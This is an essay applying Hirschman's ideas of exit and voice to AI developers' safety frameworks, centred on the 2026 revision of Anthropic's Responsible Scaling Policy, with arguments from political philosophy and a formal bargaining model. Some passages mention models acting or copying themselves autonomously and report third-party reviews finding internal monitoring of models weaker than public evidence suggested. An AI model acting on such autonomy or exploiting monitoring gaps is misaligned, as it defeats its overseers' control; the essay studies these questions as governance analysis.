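# Exit and voice as checks on AI developers and on states

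## Exit, voice and loyalty, and what an AI safety commitment is

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert O. Hirschman introduced the three terms of the title to describe how people respond when an organisation they work for, buy from or belong to gets worse. He meant them to apply to firms, voluntary organisations and states. They are relevant to the companies that build advanced AI systems because staff, investors and customers can leave a company far more easily than citizens can leave a country, and because much of what these companies have promised about safety rests on their own word.

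Hirschman wanted to know how organisations recover from avoidable decline. He assumed that any firm or government slips now and then through slack management or inattention, even when its circumstances haven't changed. Economists of his day mostly trusted competition to deal with this, since a failing firm would lose its customers and a better one would replace it. Hirschman thought it wasteful to let an organisation die when its managers could have fixed it, so he asked what would make them notice the decline and act in time.

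Exit means leaving. A customer whose bakery starts selling stale bread can switch to another without explaining why, and the baker learns of her dissatisfaction only through lost sales. Voice means trying to change an organisation without leaving it, either from within or by public protest. A parent who thinks the local school has got worse and complains to the head teacher is using voice, which takes more effort than exit and depends on somebody listening. Loyalty is the attachment that makes a dissatisfied member delay leaving. A football supporter who renews his season ticket after three bad years is loyal, and as long as he stays he has a reason to complain to the board.

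Most people who moved abroad would have to give up their job, their home and often their language, so few citizens use exit against a bad government. Constitutions protect them by strengthening voice. Constitutional voice is voice backed by enforceable rights, such as a vote, a veto, a claim in court, or an amendment procedure that the government has to follow. Unlike a petition, which is voice that ministers may ignore, an election is constitutional voice because ministers who lose it must leave office.

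### Safety frameworks and who can change them

A safety commitment is a developer's public promise about how it will limit the dangers of its models. Developers usually collect these promises in a safety framework, a document they write, publish and revise themselves. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published an early and influential framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, as Anthropic (2026) noted when announcing the policy's third version.

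The original design was a set of if-then rules. Anthropic defined "AI Safety Levels", modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Level 2 covered the models of 2023, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. Level 3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping people make biological weapons, or that showed early signs of acting and copying themselves autonomously. Each level required its own safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If tests showed that a model had reached a level, Anthropic had to have that level's safeguards in place before going further.

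California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all drew on such frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. These laws have begun to require developers to publish their own frameworks. Anthropic, however, calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses legal requirements in separate compliance documents.

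Anthropic itself decides whether to change the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, propose a revision. Since 2023, the board of directors has had to approve revisions in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic describes as external. Anthropic also promises to publish each new version, with a log of the changes, by the day the changes take effect. Until 2026, it promised to publish them before they took effect.

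An amendment to the United States Constitution normally needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and then three quarters of the states, so a government cannot remove an inconvenient limit alone, and in the meantime citizens can ask a court to enforce it. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, gives outsiders no vote on revisions. Staff can report breaches, anonymously if they wish, but conduct that breaches the policy now may not breach it after the board revises it. Anthropic lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026 on its public page, though several made only small changes.

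The policy gives the Trust one power that resembles a veto. Since February 2026, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the risk assessment if Anthropic justifies going ahead with a risky model largely by arguing that rivals' models are dangerous anyway. This is more than a right to be consulted, but the board can amend the policy after merely consulting the Trust. The Trust is therefore in a weaker position than a legislature whose powers the executive cannot change.

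Revision still takes effort. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) gives a personal account of the most important rewrite, which he led as an Anthropic employee. He began pushing for it in February 2025 and needed a year. He rejects the idea that the company can revise the policy whenever it likes. Nothing in the amendment rule explains the delay. The resistance seems to have come through voice and reputation, from people who had come to treat the policy as binding. Voice and reputation can be strong checks, but nobody can enforce them in court.

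### The revision of February 2026

The policy's best-known promise was to pause. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) undertook to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to meet the matching safety level, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's proposals, the company called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and stressed that it was adopting the policy unilaterally. The promise did not depend on what competitors did. In a footnote to the 2023 text, Anthropic stated that the danger of other companies' language models would not make the same danger acceptable in its own.

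From the beginning, Anthropic said it might loosen the rules, but only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. By May 2025 the exception had grown. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) then in force, the company still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a model needed Level 3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic would use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, depending on which safeguard was missing. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until Level 3 security was in place. But a footnote now allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another frontier developer passed a danger threshold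 without equivalent protection, since Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. In that case it would acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the American government to regulate.

Version 3.0 replaced this text on 24 February 2026. The existing rule required the board to approve such changes in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) splits the old promise into two lists. The first sets out what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. The second sets out what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following this list unilaterally.

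Two kinds of publication now do much of what the old rules did. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security and safety research, which Anthropic describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess how dangerous Anthropic's models are and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. Outside reviewers must examine a report if it covers models above a very high capability threshold and the public version leaves out important material.

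An appendix still contains some duty to delay, but that duty now depends on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads the field with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches their standard. The appendix requires no delay in the case that worries people most, a close race in which some competitors are careless.

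The company's main reason was a collective action problem, a situation in which each party would accept a restraint if the others did but loses by accepting it alone. If one developer stopped while others carried on, Anthropic argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this had not yet happened. In its announcement it added three practical difficulties:

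- Tests could no longer show that a model's biological knowledge was safe, but they could not show that it was dangerous either, which left a weak case for asking others to act.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- The safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a RAND report which judged that security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible.

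Anthropic could have defined the later levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but said it had rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit.

Karnofsky emphasizes a different reason. He had known for some time that strong regulation was unlikely, and he says the rewrite fixed a design fault. Under the old rules, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a ruinous halt, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure. His argument is serious, because a rule that punishes honest measurement can make people less safe, but he is also the person most responsible for the change.

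Many outsiders saw a broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that some of those who follow the company closely now regard developers' safety commitments as worthless. Karnofsky partly agrees with these critics. He does not believe that any frontier company would really stop for long because of such a policy, and he holds Anthropic responsible for letting people think otherwise. Both sides therefore agree that the promise was weaker than it looked. They disagree about whether the company should have withdrawn it or tried to honour it, and so about whether February 2026 was a decline in Hirschman's sense. People can turn to exit or voice before that question is settled, because they act on decline as they see it.

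A company that drops a promise to pause may also still choose to pause. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to stop development whenever it saw fit, and in November it made some use of that freedom. Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that chief executive Dario Amodei had halted the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up. According to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), the delay was to last six weeks, and Amodei said he might extend it in January. This suggests that the company did not give up restraint when it dropped the commitment. But Anthropic chose when to pause and for how long, and under its policy nobody outside the company could have required the delay or can require it to continue.

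### Who can leave, and two claims about what leaving does

Three groups can exit from an AI developer. Researchers can resign and take scarce skills to a competitor, a university or a government institute. Investors can sell their shares or decline to invest more. Customers can cancel their subscriptions or switch to another company's model. The developer needs what each group supplies, so each has at least some leverage over it.

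A member of the public who has never used Claude, owns no shares and works in another trade has nothing to withdraw, but the catastrophes these frameworks address would affect that person too. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic described thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The public can protest, vote and lobby, but people do so as citizens of states. Any protection the public gets from exit depends on members of the three groups leaving for reasons that happen to match its interests.

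There are two competing claims about how much this freedom to leave is worth. One is that easy exit does for firms what constitutional voice does for states. On this argument, citizens need votes and courts because they are stuck, whereas a company that breaks faith with its staff, backers or customers soon loses them, and its managers know it. Amodei (2026) makes a version of this case from experience in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He recalls asking new recruits who had joined because of some responsible practice to say so to the companies they had turned down. Those companies, he writes, almost always then took much more interest in the practice. He thinks customers sometimes have the same effect. Amodei is an interested party, and his example concerns people choosing which firm to join, which is easier than resigning from one. Still, it describes a real way that the freedom to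 go elsewhere could raise standards.

The opposing claim is that easy exit removes the employees who would resist weaker commitments. If those who care most about safety resign first, the next revision meets less opposition inside the company. Karnofsky's account partly supports this claim, although he does not draw the conclusion himself. He writes that safety frameworks get most of their effect from employees who take them seriously, and he doubts that any wording could make a company safer if nobody there valued safety.

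The two claims imply different outcomes for a change like that of February 2026. If exit can substitute for constitutional voice, departures, or the fear of them, should hurt a developer enough to make it keep or restore its commitments. If exit mainly removes objectors, we should expect people to leave, the new policy to stand, and those who remain to accept the next one more readily.

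## Whether the freedom to leave makes a vote unnecessary

People who claim that easy exit can replace a vote assume that it is hard to leave a state and easy to leave a firm. Philosophers have argued about both assumptions, first the one about states and later the one about ordinary firms, and some of their arguments apply to AI developers.

### How few people leave their country

In 2024 about 304 million people, or 3.7 per cent of the world's population, were international migrants, according to UN DESA's *International Migrant Stock 2024* (2025). In 1990 the share was 2.9 per cent, according to UN figures.

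Even 3.7 per cent probably overstates how often people use exit against a government. The Migration Policy Institute's *Immigrant and Emigrant Populations by Country of Origin and Destination, Mid-2024 Estimates* explains that the figure counts everyone who lives outside their country of birth, or non-citizens where a country doesn't record birthplace. It therefore includes people who moved decades ago, and is much higher than the share who leave in any one year. It also includes many who moved for work or family and had no complaint against the state they left.

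A low migration figure does not prove that citizens are stuck, because contented people stay at home too. The barriers to leaving are better evidence. *Little Republics* (González-Ricoy, 2021) lists legal, linguistic, financial and emotional ones. An emigrant also needs another state to let her in, so a citizen with every right to leave may still have nowhere to go. Some people go without permission, and the UN migration agency's *World Migration Report 2026* (IOM, 2026) found that closing legal routes shifts migration onto irregular and more dangerous ones.

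People have left their countries in large numbers when another country would take them in. Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* that the United States owed its existence and growth to millions of decisions to leave rather than to stay and protest. But most people in most countries have never been able to leave on bearable terms.

### Whether staying counts as consent

One old defence of government, often associated with John Locke, is that people who could leave a country but stay have tacitly consented to its rulers and promised to obey them. David Hume gave the best-known reply in *Of the Original Contract* (1748).

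Hume thought that staying in a country could count as consent only where a person believes that the matter depends on his choice. People born under an established government generally believe that they owe it allegiance by birth, so he considered it absurd to infer a choice from their staying. A poor peasant or artisan could not leave anyway, because he knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on low wages. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man does not consent to the captain's authority by remaining on board, since his only alternative is to jump into the sea and drown. Some rulers also forbid their subjects to leave, as Muscovite rulers once did on pain of death.

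Hume allowed that a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws comes closer than others to real tacit consent. A recruit at an AI developer is in a similar position, because she can read the company's published safety framework and compare it with those of its rivals before deciding whether to join.

It is less clear what a researcher agreed to by joining Anthropic in early 2024, when the company had a promise to pause and a board that could amend it. People who accept a procedure do not thereby approve of every result, though one could argue that by accepting the board's power to amend the promise, she accepted whatever the board later did with that power. Hume's ship suggests a better test, which is whether she had a tolerable way to leave when the terms changed in February 2026.

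### Movable wealth as a check on rulers

People who never consented to a government might still benefit from the freedom to leave, if rulers behave better for fear of losing them. Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, traced this idea through several kinds of society. He began with small bands such as those of the Nambikuara of central Brazil, where families who found a chief too demanding joined another band. He argued that no large state forms where people can leave that easily, and a state cannot survive if its citizens can leave easily and do so whenever they are dissatisfied.

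European states of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries had largely stopped regions from breaking away, but trade was creating wealth that could cross borders. Montesquieu called this movable wealth, and included in it money, company stock, ships and merchandise. He put particular hope in the bill of exchange, a written payment order that let a merchant move his fortune abroad without carrying coin, so that a king who tried to seize it would find it gone. Montesquieu concluded that rulers now had to govern more wisely than they might have intended, because sudden arbitrary acts no longer worked.

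Adam Smith applied similar reasoning to taxes. An official can see how much land a man owns, and the man cannot take it with him, but capital is easy to hide and move, so its owner "is properly a citizen of the world". If a government pried into his affairs to tax him heavily, he would take his capital elsewhere, and the work it had paid for would stop. Governments therefore settled for loose estimates of people's capital. In 1778 the French economist Turgot made a similar argument about the movement of people, writing that the chance to escape to America would oblige European governments to become just and enlightened.

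Hirschman thought this reasoning was weaker by the 1970s, when capital moved far more easily than in Smith's day. Its owners often moved it when a government planned to tax extreme privilege or share out growth more fairly. The threat of moving capital, which had once restrained arbitrary kings, could now block reforms that most citizens wanted. He expected small countries to suffer most. In the largest countries, capitalists had nowhere better to go, so they used voice instead, by trying to sway public opinion.

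In both periods, rulers give way on the matters that the people able to leave care about. Other subjects may also have gained when Montesquieu's king stopped seizing merchants' fortunes, because they too feared arbitrary power. But the poor lose when a modern government drops a tax on the rich. Hirschman also stressed that differences in wealth make the freedom to leave very unequal. A government that fears losing its people does not always improve, either. In the 1950s both Ireland and East Germany were losing people at an alarming rate. Ireland adopted an economic plan meant to keep them, while East Germany built the Berlin Wall.

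### Dahl's argument that firms should be democracies

If citizens need votes because they cannot easily leave, employees might seem not to need them. The American political scientist Robert Dahl denied this. In *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985) he argued that employees have a moral right to an equal say in running their firm. Mayer (2001), in *Robert Dahl and the Right to Workplace Democracy*, who rejects the conclusion, sets out the seven conditions on which Dahl rested it:

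- The association's rules bind all its members.
- Members deliberate before the association adopts a rule.
- Only people who are subject to the binding decisions should make them.
- Each person's good deserves equal consideration.
- Each adult member is the final judge of his or her own interests.
- The adult members are roughly equally qualified to decide which matters need a binding collective decision.
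- When several people have equally valid claims to something that can be divided equally, each should get an equal share.

Votes can be divided equally, so if all seven conditions hold, each member has a right to an equal share of power. Dahl assumed that the conditions hold in a state and argued that they also hold in a firm. If he is right, anyone who accepts this argument for democracy in the state must also accept it for the firm, or reject it for both.

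Dahl expected objections to two of the conditions. The first was that a firm's rules are not binding, since managers cannot imprison anyone. He replied that managers can dismiss people, and that the threat of losing a livelihood is severe enough to make obedience less than fully voluntary. The second was that employees are less qualified than investors to judge what is good for the firm. He replied that employees usually lose more when a firm declines, because a wealthy investor can switch investments more easily than a worker can switch jobs. Employees therefore have at least as much reason to think about the long run.

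### The objection that employees can leave

The philosopher Richard Arneson challenged the condition about binding rules. On his view, a rule binds a person in the relevant sense only if she has no reasonable alternative to living under it. Most employees could work elsewhere, so by staying they accept their lack of power and suffer no injustice. Citizens rarely have that option, so they need a vote. In Arneson's words, "having options and enjoying democratic rights may be substitutes for one another". He accepted that workers in an isolated town with a single employer would therefore have a claim to a vote, and that citizens of a dictatorship would have a weaker claim if they could easily move to a neighboring democracy with the same culture.

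González-Ricoy points out that two different ideas support this objection. One applies Locke's idea of consent to workplaces instead of countries. The other is that the risk of losing valuable staff gives managers a reason not to abuse them. A good reply to one may not answer the other.

Many defenders of workplace democracy reply that quitting is harder than Arneson supposes. Dahl thought workers often lost so much by leaving that membership of a firm was in practice compulsory. The political theorists Hélène Landemore and Isabelle Ferreras revived his comparison of firm and state in 2016. They argue, as Richard (2019) reports in *Democratic equilibria*, that workers with specialised expertise often have few other places to use it, and that most workers have no other job to go to. González-Ricoy adds that non-compete clauses, the loss of pay that comes with seniority, and ties to colleagues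 also make leaving harder. The Blog of the APA's *Towards a Democratic Economy* (2025) makes the same argument and adds that a worker who quits may lose unemployment benefits.

These replies depend on facts about labour markets, which vary. The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson makes an argument in *Private Government* (2017) that depends on them less. She calls a government private when it can give people orders and punish disobedience while treating its decisions as none of their business. By this definition most American workplaces are private governments, and the right to quit does not change that. To say otherwise, she writes, would be like saying that Mussolini was not a dictator because Italians could emigrate. She concedes that the right to emigrate may give rulers some reason to restrain themselves. But a worker who leaves one private government usually has to join another,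 and being free to choose among them does not justify any of them. Anderson compares this freedom to the freedom people in communist Eastern Europe would have had if they could have moved to any country behind the Iron Curtain.

Mayer, who accepts Dahl's reply about how hard it is to leave, offers a simpler counterexample. Many Americans could leave their town more easily than their job, yet few people would say that this makes a local dictatorship acceptable. González-Ricoy's explanation is that a town's government affects its residents' basic interests every day for as long as they live there. He thinks that managers have similar continuing authority over staff, so easy exit may weaken the case for a vote but does not remove it. The example would be stronger if moving house were really easy, but it is still a problem for the view that the option to leave and a vote are straightforward substitutes.

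Mayer nevertheless sides with Arneson about firms, because of how people enter them. A state or a town imposes its rules on whoever lives in its territory, but a firm has no power over anyone until she accepts its job offer, which may include having no vote. Mayer therefore thinks employees have no moral right to democracy at work, though he leaves open whether it would do enough good to be worth adopting anyway.

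### A researcher, a shareholder and a subscriber

A well-paid AI researcher takes orders from managers who can dismiss her, so Dahl's point about binding rules applies to her as it does to a warehouse worker. The replies about what workers lose by quitting apply to her much less well. Only a few companies have the computing power her specialism may require, as Landemore and Ferreras would expect, but if those companies are competing to hire her, their small number does her little harm. She may still lose money and colleagues by leaving, but seldom her livelihood. Anderson herself exempts people at the top of corporate hierarchies, along with star academics and elite athletes, because they do negotiate their terms.

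González-Ricoy makes a similar concession about engineers and doctors with scarce skills. He compares them to the actor Gérard Depardieu, who was able to leave France after obtaining Russian citizenship in 2013. He argues that France still needs checks on its government because most French people are not in Depardieu's position. That is a good reason to protect a developer's cleaners and junior administrators, but it does not show that the researcher needs the same protection.

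Anderson's point about which options are available does apply to AI developers. Suppose no leading developer promises to pause even if its rivals don't. A researcher who wants to work for one that does won't find it, however often she changes employers. Competition for her skills will get her a better salary and perhaps a better manager, but she can't choose the commitment unless some company decides to offer it.

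The shareholder's position is different because nobody at the company gives him orders. Dahl held that only people subject to an association's decisions should make them, and on that principle a shareholder has no claim to a vote. But company law usually gives votes to shareholders and not to staff. The arguments about dismissal and lost livelihoods don't apply to the shareholder either. He is much closer to Smith's owner of capital, who protects himself by moving his capital elsewhere. Exit works well for him if he can sell before the price falls.

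A subscriber to Claude has even less in common with Dahl's worker. In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued that an employer has no more authority over an employee than a shopper has over her grocer, since either side can end the relationship. Anderson rejects the comparison because workers, unlike grocers, cannot separate themselves from what they sell, so whoever buys their labour also commands them. The subscriber, however, is a shopper who can cancel if the product gets worse, and she loses little by doing so unless she has built a business around it. She therefore does not need a vote to protect herself from Anthropic as a supplier.

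The exit objection is stronger for these three people than for most of the workers Dahl and Anderson had in mind. But that debate is about whether managers may govern employees without giving them a say, and a safety commitment mainly protects people outside the company. Even if Dahl's argument succeeded completely, only staff would get a vote. Staff who own stock or share the board's view of the competition might well have voted for the February 2026 revision, which was led by an employee, Karnofsky.

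### Protecting members and keeping promises to others

Voice can protect members from their organisation, and it can also hold the organisation to a promise it has made to other people. For example, a care home might promise residents' families a minimum number of staff at night, and the manager might then cut staffing below it. A nurse who objects because she is now overworked can solve her problem by finding another job. But if she objects because the residents are in danger, quitting doesn't make them safer, and they have one nurse fewer until the manager replaces her.

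Easy exit is a reasonable substitute for a vote when the nurse objects to her own workload. She bears the harm, she can escape it by leaving, and a manager who wants to keep her has a reason to reduce it. None of this holds for the promise to the families. The residents bear that harm, and they remain in the building after the nurse leaves. The manager risks losing her only if she cares enough about the residents to quit, and he may find it cheaper to hire someone who cares less.

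A promise to pause AI development is of the second kind. A researcher who resigned over the February revision would no longer be helping a company whose policy she thought wrong, which may matter a great deal to her, but the promise would still be gone. Her resignation could help to restore it only indirectly, if the company missed her badly enough, understood why she had left and expected others to follow.

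Arneson's own reasoning supports the distinction. He held that citizens need a democratic say so that the consequences they cannot avoid will at least be tolerable. A researcher can avoid a bad manager or a dull project by resigning, but not a catastrophe caused by her former employer's model. On Arneson's test, her freedom to quit is therefore no substitute for a say over that danger. But nobody else can avoid the catastrophe either, so her claim to a say is the same as everyone else's, and it supports laws and public votes rather than a special vote for staff.

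The better argument for giving staff a formal say is that they can see a commitment weakening before outsiders do, and some of them understand the tests it depends on. Mayer's view is compatible with this argument, since he would judge workplace democracy by its results. Staff would then have enforceable rights as protectors of a promise to the public, in addition to their freedom to leave. But they might not use those rights for the public's benefit, because the people who know most about a developer's models also tend to have the most to gain from its success.

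## How leaving can discipline an organisation

A researcher who resigns over a weakened safety commitment can help restore it only if her departure changes what the managers do. Hirschman explained how departures can change managers' behaviour at a firm that sells to ordinary customers, but his explanation depends on several conditions that AI developers only partly meet.

### From worse quality to a repair

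Suppose a baker switches to cheaper flour without changing his prices, and the bread gets worse. Some customers notice and, without complaining, start buying from the shop across the road. Losing them reduces the baker's takings enough to worry him, so he traces the problem to the flour and goes back to his old supplier.

Hirschman separately analysed how many customers leave when quality falls by a given amount and how managers react when the firm loses a given amount of money as a result. He thought managers would probably ignore a small loss and restore quality after a moderate one. A very large loss would bankrupt the firm before any improvement took effect.

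A firm needs some customers who notice when quality falls and others who don't. Suppose a baker with 1,000 customers switches to cheaper flour. He would notice losing 50 customers and would have to close if he lost 400. If only ten can taste the difference and leave, he doesn't notice and keeps using the cheap flour. If all of them can and they leave at once, he has to close before he can fix the bread. If 150 leave, he gets a warning, and the other 850, whom Hirschman called inert, keep paying him while he fixes the problem. Hirschman thought a market might be disastrously unstable if every shopper compared products carefully, as shoppers are usually advised to do.

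An AI developer has a mix of alert and inert researchers if a few study every revision of its safety framework and the rest do not. It most needs the inert researchers to stay while it makes repairs when the decline is in something slow to fix, such as the security of its model weights. It needs this less when the problem is a deleted promise, which a board can restore in one meeting. The alert researchers warn the developer by leaving, but they may also be the people who would have argued for the repair. If those who care most leave first, their absence can cancel the benefit of the warning.

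The baker also has to work out why people left, because he can't tell from lower takings whether the flour, the price or the new parking restrictions are to blame. Similarly, managers who lose five researchers may decide that a rival simply paid better. Amodei asked recruits to tell the companies they had turned down what had attracted them to Anthropic, which added voice to exit and made their reasons harder to misread.

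### When rival firms swap members

Hirschman noticed that competition can hide a firm's loss of customers. If several firms' products get worse in the same way, each firm loses customers to its rivals but also gains customers from them.

Suppose three developers with 1,000 researchers each weaken their safety commitments in the same month. Each loses 60 unhappy researchers, 30 to each rival, and hires 30 from each. In all, 180 people have left their employer, but no company is smaller. Managers who count only new arrivals may even conclude that their policy is popular.

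Hirschman thought competition could be worse than monopoly when competing products share the same faults. Customers keep switching brands in search of a better product that nobody makes, whereas customers of a monopoly would have to complain. If all the big car makers sell unsafe cars, a driver who switches from one to another puts no pressure on the industry, but a public campaign might.

Researchers who change employers in search of a firm promise to pause may be in the same position as that driver, with developers just exchanging dissatisfied staff. But some researchers go to universities or government institutes, so developers do lose staff overall. And if one developer kept a stricter commitment that researchers valued, its rivals would start to lose more people to it than they gained from it. So exit between developers can discipline them only if at least one offers something better.

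### When members cannot see the decline

A baker's customers can judge the flour by eating the bread. But a subscriber could use Claude every day without learning anything about how well Anthropic monitors its models for signs of misbehaviour, because a lapse in monitoring need not make the answers worse.

Changes to the wording of Anthropic's policy are public, but it is much harder to see how well the company carries the policy out. The Risk Reports that Anthropic introduced in February 2026 are meant to help with this. The August *Risk Report* (2026) has a long appendix on how the company monitors its own staff's use of its models, including a section on the limitations of that monitoring. But the public version leaves some material out.

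METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

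A customer or investor who had read only the public report would have thought too highly of the monitoring and had less reason to leave. The review was fairly light and based only on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication. Anthropic therefore let the public see an unflattering judgement, but withheld the examples behind it.

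METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, reports a deeper investigation into how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. This may be a good reason, since speeding up rivals could make everyone less safe, but it leaves outsiders little means of checking METR's conclusions. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but added that those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

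Full access would not solve the whole problem. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. They report results on tests of whether models behave as intended, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on the tests. Even an alert researcher inside the company may therefore be unsure whether safety has declined. That researcher still sees more than a subscriber does, and outsiders often cannot exit at the right moment unless the researcher or a reviewer tells them what has changed.

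### A game between a developer and a researcher

When everyone can see the decline and a departure would be noticed, whether the threat of exit works depends on how much each side needs the other. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) presents this as a game between a government and a citizen. The same game can describe a developer and one of its researchers.

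Before the game begins, the developer has weakened a safety commitment, gaining 1 while the researcher loses 1. She can leave, speak up, or stay and say nothing. If she speaks up, the developer either restores the commitment or ignores her, and if it ignores her, she decides again whether to leave. Leaving is worth E to her, compared with 0 for staying on the new terms. Speaking up lowers her payoff by c, through effort or damage to her career. Keeping her is worth L to the developer. Both c and L are greater than zero.

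| How the game ends | Researcher gets | Developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | E | 1 |
| She stays and says nothing | 0 | 1 + L |
| She speaks and the developer restores the commitment | 1 − c | L |
| She speaks, the developer ignores her and she leaves | E − c | 1 |
| She speaks, the developer ignores her and she stays | −c | 1 + L |

We can solve the game by working backwards from its last decision. A researcher whom the developer has ignored has already incurred c, so she leaves only if E is greater than 0, which is the condition for credible exit. If E is 0 or less, the developer knows she will stay and does better by ignoring her, because it keeps both the benefit and the researcher. If E is greater than 0, ignoring her means losing her. The developer then gets L by giving way and 1 by letting her go, so it gives way only if L, which measures its dependence on her, is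 greater than 1.

Before speaking, the researcher can work out how the developer will respond. If she expects it to ignore her, she has no reason to speak, so she either leaves or stays quietly. If she expects it to give way, she speaks if 1 − c is at least E. If E is larger, she prefers to leave, even though the developer would have given way.

With the cost of speaking set at 0.2, four researchers might fare as follows.

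| E | L | What happens | Researcher gets | Developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | She speaks and the developer gives way | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | She leaves at once | 0.3 | 1 |
| −0.2 | 1.5 | She stays silent | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | She leaves without speaking | 0.9 | 1 |

Only the researcher in the top row gets the commitment back. The researcher whom the developer values at 0.6 has equally good prospects elsewhere, but the developer would rather keep its gain than keep her, so complaining would only reduce her payoff from 0.3 to 0.1. The researcher with nowhere better to go is worth as much to the developer as the one in the top row, but the developer can safely ignore her, and this is its best result of the four.

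In the bottom row, the developer would have restored the commitment if she had asked, and would have ended up with 1.5 instead of 1. She doesn't ask, because an excellent offer elsewhere is worth more to her than a restored commitment minus the trouble of fighting for it. Clark and colleagues compare her to wealthy parents who could force a state school to improve but send their children to a private one instead.

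When a researcher leaves silently, an outsider cannot tell whether the company could spare her or would have given way if she had complained. Silence among those who stay is just as hard to interpret, because even a company that depends heavily on its staff can ignore them if they have nowhere better to go. Clark and colleagues make this point about East Germany, whose communist government looked stable and independent of its citizens until 1989.

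The game also differs from Hirschman's account of what makes voice effective. He thought people often decide whether to leave by judging whether complaining would work. In the game, complaining works only because the person could leave. On this view, a person has influence only if they have a good outside offer and the company needs them.

If the developer could foresee this, it would never weaken the commitment in the top or bottom row, because it would end up with no more than the 1.5 it had before. The threat of exit would then work without anyone leaving or complaining, so an outsider would see nothing happen. A developer that loses valued staff over a weakened commitment has probably misjudged what they wanted or how good their other offers were.

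The influence people gain from being able to leave can also work against safety. Clark and colleagues note that a government may have taken away an unfair privilege, in which case restoring it would be no improvement. Similarly, an engineer whom rivals are eager to hire could threaten to leave unless the company runs fewer safety checks before a release.

The game also assumes that the researcher loses exactly as much as the developer gains. A safety commitment mostly protects other people, so she may care about it less than that. If restoring it were worth only 0.4 to her, speaking would bring her 0.2 at best, and a researcher with an outside option of 0.3 would silently leave even a developer that badly needed her.

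### Bargaining, and what leaders try to suppress

The developer in this game can only restore the whole commitment or ignore the complaint. In practice it might restore part. If it restored enough to be worth 0.4 to the researcher it values at 0.6, she would stay, since leaving is worth only 0.3 to her, and the developer would have 1.2 instead of 1.

*A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach 2006) allows for compromises of this kind. A policy can take any value from 0 to 1. The members of an organisation get that value and its leaders get the remainder. If the members leave, they get qC and the leaders get qL. Because qC and qL add up to less than 1, there is always some policy that both sides prefer to the members leaving. Before the leaders choose a policy, the members can organise themselves, which reduces their payoff by w.

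Organised members bargain with the leaders, and the two sides share equally what they gain by avoiding a break, so the members get (1 + qC − qL)/2. Leaders make unorganised members a take-it-or-leave-it offer of qC, which is just enough to stop them leaving. The members therefore organise if w is less than the difference between these two amounts, (1 − qC − qL)/2.

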